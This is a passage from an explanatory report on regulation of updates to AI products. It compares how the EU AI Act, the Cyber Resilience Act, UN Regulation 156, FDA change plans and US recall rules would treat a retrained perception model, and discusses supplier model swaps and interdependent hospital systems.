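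The provider of a high-risk system, usually its maker, must carry out a conformity assessment before selling it, to show that it meets the Act's requirements on matters such as risk management, human oversight and accuracy. The system needs a new assessment after a substantial modification. The amended law, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines a substantial modification as a change after the sale that was "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment". The change must also either affect compliance with the requirements or alter the purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

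The maker can therefore avoid a second assessment by describing future changes in the first. The Act states this explicitly for systems that continue to learn after the sale. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026), a June paper for the think tank CERRE, adds that the changes must stay within the limits of the original risk assessment. The maker can choose strategically how broad to make that assessment, much as it can when writing a plan for the FDA.

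For unplanned changes, the word "affect" is hard to interpret. If the maker of the retrained perception model hadn't planned the update, a literal reading of the law might require a new assessment because accuracy has changed, even if the device is now safer. The Blue Guide, the EU's general guide to product rules, suggests a narrower test: a change is substantial if it creates a new hazard or raises the level of risk. Under this test, the update might not be substantial for a slow delivery robot, because its false alarms do little harm, but it might be for a faster machine with the same model.

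Schnurr proposes that the European Commission publish examples of changes that do and do not require a new assessment, and list the places where changes occur, such as the model, its tools and data sources, its safety filters and the arrangements for human oversight. Schnurr warns against reading the law so broadly that makers stop improving their products for fear of a new assessment. Apple and Microsoft were among the companies that gave support or input to the series that included the paper. They could benefit from a narrower reading, though CERRE states that they bear no responsibility for the contents.

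Under the Blue Guide, a maker doing a new assessment doesn't have to repeat tests on aspects of the product that the change didn't affect. This works well for a machine with a new motor and an unchanged casing, but it is much harder to apply to a retrained model, because negative flips (cases the old model got right and the new one gets wrong) can turn up almost anywhere.

A hospital or reseller that substantially modifies a high-risk device becomes its provider and takes on the provider's obligations. The original maker generally has to help by providing information and technical access, but the Act doesn't appear to require whoever made the change to tell the original maker about it.

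These rules don't apply yet. The EU postponed them in 2026, partly because the technical standards weren't ready. Only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared by October 2026. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated that month, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems with a listed purpose and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

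The guidelines on substantial modification are late too. The Commission planned to write them in 2026, according to its *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*. In June Schnurr still described them as forthcoming. The amended law, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 96*, requires the Commission to issue them but sets no deadline. The Commission has made more progress on guidelines for which systems count as high-risk. It published a draft in May and took comments until 23 June, according to William Fry's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*.

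Makers of industrial and household robots may face a similar test sooner. The EU's new Machinery Regulation applies from January 2027, and Schnurr notes that it defines substantial modification similarly.

### Security updates under the Cyber Resilience Act

The laws on cars, medical devices and high-risk AI mainly restrict what makers may change. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act also requires makers to send updates. It covers most connected products with software, but not cars or medical devices, which have their own security rules.

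The main duties of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act apply from 11 December 2027. Makers must then fix vulnerabilities without delay and provide free security updates, normally for at least five years. Where appropriate, devices must install these updates automatically by default, but owners must be able to opt out or postpone them. Makers must also keep security fixes separate from new features where technically feasible, though a maker could argue that it isn't feasible when both are in the same model weights.

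According to the European Commission's page *Cyber Resilience Act*, makers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents since 11 September 2026. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the problem and a full notification within 72 hours. For an exploited vulnerability, they must also send a final report no later than 14 days after a fix or other corrective measure becomes available.

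This duty would not cover every serious flaw. A maker that learned today of a flaw like the Bluetooth one in Unitree's robots would not have to report it as actively exploited until someone used it in an attack.

The Act's test for substantial modification has almost the same structure as the AI Act's. According to Schnurr, the Commission tells makers in draft guidance to consider whether an update opens new routes of attack or makes a known risk more likely or more harmful. The retrained perception model would probably pass, since it wasn't a change to security. But if its false alarms let a stranger stop a robot by holding up a certain picture, the update has opened a new route of attack, and the maker would need to examine it more closely. The Commission has also published practical guidance for makers, announced in *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience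 Act implementation*.

### One update, six results

The table applies each set of rules to the retrained model as if that law covered the device and were already in force.

| Rules | What decides whether the maker needs approval | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 156 | Whether the original approval still covers the vehicle | New approval or extension if the model controls an approved function such as emergency braking |
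| China's February 2025 notice | Whether the listed parameters change and whether the update removes a defect | A filing, a permit or a recall |
| FDA change control plan | Whether the change meets the targets in the plan | Outside the plan because of the false alarms; probably a new application |
| EU AI Act | Whether the change was unplanned and affects compliance or purpose | Probably a new assessment, unless the first one allowed for more false alarms |
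| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Whether the change affects security requirements or purpose | No new assessment, unless the false alarms open a new route of attack |
| US vehicle recalls | No approval before release | Immediate release, with a recall if the false alarms turn out to be a safety defect |

Under the US vehicle rules, a fleet gets better detection at once, but drivers are the first to find out how dangerous the false alarms are. The FDA's rules spare patients the extra false alarms but make them wait for the better detection. If misses do much more harm than false alarms, the wait can injure people. None of the rules can remove this conflict, because nobody knows the true value of w when the maker has to decide.

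### When another company changes the cloud model

All of these rules work best when the maker changes its own product. If a robot's perception model runs on another company's server, that company could replace it with the version that detects more objects and raises more false alarms, and the robot's maker may not know.

UN Regulation 156 defines a software update as a package that brings software to a new version, and software as part of an electronic control system. A new AI model on a supplier's server fits these definitions poorly. The car's software identification number would stay the same, and owners would receive no notice.

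An FDA plan could include a change of cloud model, but the maker would have to test the new model under its protocol before patients depended on it. It couldn't do that if the supplier switched models overnight.

The AI Act requires the maker to have a written agreement with its suppliers about the information and technical access it needs, but Schnurr finds the Act "largely silent" on how companies should tell each other about changes. A supplier with many customers may not know that one of them uses its model in a robot. A general-purpose model also usually has no conformity assessment of its own, so there is no approved version to compare the new one with. Schnurr discusses a vendor that replaces the general-purpose model in its recruitment software with a newer one. Although one company controls that swap, it is still unclear whether the change is substantial unless the first assessment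 allowed for it.

Makers can reduce the problem by contract if the supplier offers dated versions and gives enough notice for testing before it withdraws one. A maker with 500 test devices needs 60 days without a failure to rule out a fault that occurs once in 10,000 device-days. Kim's figures for Anthropic's retired models include notice periods as short as 60 days, so such a test could leave no time for repairs.

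### Systems that depend on each other

A change to one product can also cause problems in another that hasn't been changed. Schnurr gives the example of a hospital with four AI systems from different companies. The first estimates the risk of surgery for each patient. An anaesthesia adviser and a ward alarm system both use its rating, and a fourth system uses results from the ward to help plan beds and discharges.

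The maker of the first system retrains it, which makes it more accurate for elderly patients. The change was part of the maker's plan, so it needs no new assessment. But suppose the hospital operates on 1,000 patients a month and the new version moves 50 of them from high risk to low risk. The alarm system is less sensitive for low-risk patients, to spare the nurses unnecessary alarms. Those 50 patients' readings will now have to be worse before it alerts anyone, and the alarm system's maker never tested it with patients divided this way.

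UN Regulation 156 requires a carmaker to look for such dependencies, and the carmaker controls most of the systems involved. In the hospital, each of the four companies knows its own product, but only the hospital knows how the products connect. Schnurr leaves open who should be responsible. The hospital could test the whole chain after every update, but it would need suppliers to announce their updates and staff who can run the tests.

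### Small steps and unannounced abilities

Many small updates can add up to a large change. If each monthly update increases false alarms by 5%, no single update looks important, but after a year the device gives 1.05^12 ≈ 1.8 times as many false alarms as at the start. A fixed limit, like the one in an FDA plan, catches this as soon as the total crosses it. A maker that compares each version only with the previous one will never notice the total increase. Schnurr suggests that EU authorities could require periodic checks on whether a series of small updates amounts to a substantial modification, though this would add to makers' work.

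A new ability can also escape the AI Act's test because the Act defines a system's intended purpose by what the provider states in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. A robot sold to fold laundry still has that purpose after an update that also lets it open medicine bottles, as long as the provider doesn't advertise the new ability. The other half of the test, on compliance, could still apply because the ability creates a risk that the first assessment didn't cover, but someone has to discover the ability before they can assess it.

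A staged rollout may be the best way to find out what an update does, but the legal status of such trials is also uncertain. The AI Act exempts research and testing before a product goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. Schnurr notes that if a maker tries a new version inside a service that is already on sale, the authorities could treat this as research or as a release of the modified system. If they treat it as a release, the maker of a high-risk system might need a new assessment before any household receives the update, even though the maker needs those households to find out what the update does.

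The Act separately allows high-risk systems to be tested in the real world, provided there is a test plan, official oversight and informed consent from the people who take part. That consent may be hard to get from everyone a household robot meets.
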